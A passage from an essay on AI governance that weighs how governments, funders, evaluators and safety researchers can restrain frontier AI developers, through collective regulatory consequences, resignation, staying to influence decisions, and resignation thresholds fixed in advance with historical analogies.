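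A government can make that true by treating an accident at one developer as a reason to restrict all of them until they show that they don't share the fault. The nuclear regulator did roughly this after Three Mile Island. This policy would be unfair to careful companies but would give them a reason to watch careless ones. The Senate draft's power to block unsafe models could provide the threat. Congress would probably also need to settle how antitrust law applies, since competitors normally break it when they agree to hold back a product. Rubio-Licht doubts that the Trump administration would help, because it rejects the industry's warnings about the risks.

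### Leaving

A patron can also end the relationship. Governments seldom need to, because they can regulate a developer without supporting it. The choice therefore falls mainly on advocates, funders, evaluators and the developer's own staff.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving or by staying and complaining. Leaving weakens complaint, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained loudest. When American aid to Pakistan stopped in 1990, most training of Pakistani officers in the United States stopped too. Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and by then American officials knew fewer of its commanders.

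The effect of leaving depends on what the patron takes away. An advocate who withdraws an endorsement removes some of the developer's credibility and can still criticise it from outside, so little is lost. A funder's departure matters while a company is small, but hardly at all once it has billions in revenue. Staff have the most power if they act together. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave, although they were acting against the board meant to protect the company's mission.

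Google's employees used the same power to restrain the company. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, after nearly seven years, which is longer than many voluntary commitments last.

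People who leave a developer sometimes add to the problem they were worried about. Several researchers left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how it handled safety, and founded Anthropic. Anthropic wrote the first safety framework and gave outside evaluators unusual access. It also became another competitor at the frontier, so its rivals felt they had less time for testing. It is unclear which effect was larger.

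#### The argument for staying, premise by premise

A safety researcher who disagrees with a developer's conduct and stays usually relies on something like the following:

1. The developer will go on whether or not I leave.
2. While I am here, I sometimes change a decision.
3. My replacement would change fewer.
4. My work and my name help the developer less than my influence restrains it.
5. If any of this stops being true, I will notice and leave.

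A developer will carry on whatever nearly any one employee does, but a large enough group can change its course, as happened at OpenAI in 2023 and Google in 2018. A researcher who thinks the developer will go on regardless should at least find out how many colleagues are reasoning the same way.

A researcher who has worked inside a company for two years should be able to name a decision they changed. Advisers are poor judges of their own influence, so it is worth asking a colleague who would admit it if there were none. How the researcher compares with a likely replacement depends on the job. A company can easily hire another engineer to write tests, but it may leave a post empty if the last person in it embarrassed the company, and then the restraint that person provided disappears.

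The strongest objection is that a researcher can help the developer more than they restrain it. Safety work often makes a product more useful, and a respected name reassures customers, recruits and legislators. A researcher can restrain one decision a year and still speed the company up the rest of the time. I know of no good way to measure the net effect from inside the company, and the people best placed to estimate it are paid by the company.

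A researcher who promises to resign if they notice problems may not keep that promise, because people change with their surroundings. Staying therefore preserves the choice to leave less well than it seems to, even though leaving later is always possible and coming back often isn't. If a researcher has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing the willingness to resign, through friendship, shares or habit, the chance that they still have it after five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the option to leave is worth about a third of what it seemed to be at the start.

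The argument for leaving also has gaps. Its supporters assume that people outside the company will notice the resignation and respond, and that the person who resigns will be more useful elsewhere. Jan Leike's public criticism of OpenAI in 2024 drew wide attention, partly because few people that senior had said such things. A fifth or tenth resignation gets less attention, and a quiet one, perhaps under an agreement not to criticise the company, sends no signal.

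#### Fixing the threshold in advance

On balance, staying is reasonable for someone who can name a decision they changed and has decided in advance what would make them leave. Stephen Watts, a political scientist at RAND, gives similar advice to states. In *The Limits of Small Footprints*, he reports that across 72 insurgencies that ended after the Cold War, governments with inclusive politics and reasonably capable institutions failed to get an acceptable outcome in 13 per cent of cases, while governments with neither failed in 60 per cent. He concludes that attaching conditions to support achieves little with a strategically important partner, but that a patron should still screen its partners carefully and set "red lines" that end its support. For a funder or a prospective employee, the screening comes before the first grant or the first day at work.

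Washington's own red lines show how such rules fail. Reagan and Bush kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and Congress exempted Egypt from the law on coups. In both cases, the people who had to apply the rule would suffer from applying it and had a way around it. A researcher might instead write: "I will resign if the company releases a model above one of its own thresholds without the safeguards its framework requires today, and has not published its reasons within thirty days." Without the word "today", the company could weaken this commitment by rewriting its framework.

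The researcher should give the text to somebody outside the company and let them decide whether the condition has been met. Selling shares beforehand, where the rules allow it, removes one reason to hesitate. Publishing the threshold also raises r, since the developer knows what will follow, though it may stop just short of the threshold. Smaller steps, such as a written objection to the board after one breach and public criticism after another, help with that.

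Researchers who would resign only if others did too can deposit pledges with a lawyer, who reveals them once, say, fifty people have signed. Nobody then has to go first, and the developer would face something closer to the threat of mass resignation that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI.

Evaluators lose the most by leaving. If METR stopped working with Anthropic, the public would lose its best source of information on how the company's models are affecting its own research, and no other organisation has a right to take METR's place. METR's threshold for leaving should therefore depend on what it may publish. It can accept redactions as long as it can tell readers that they exist and whether they change the conclusion. If a developer took away that right, the evaluator should leave, because its presence would reassure the public without informing it.
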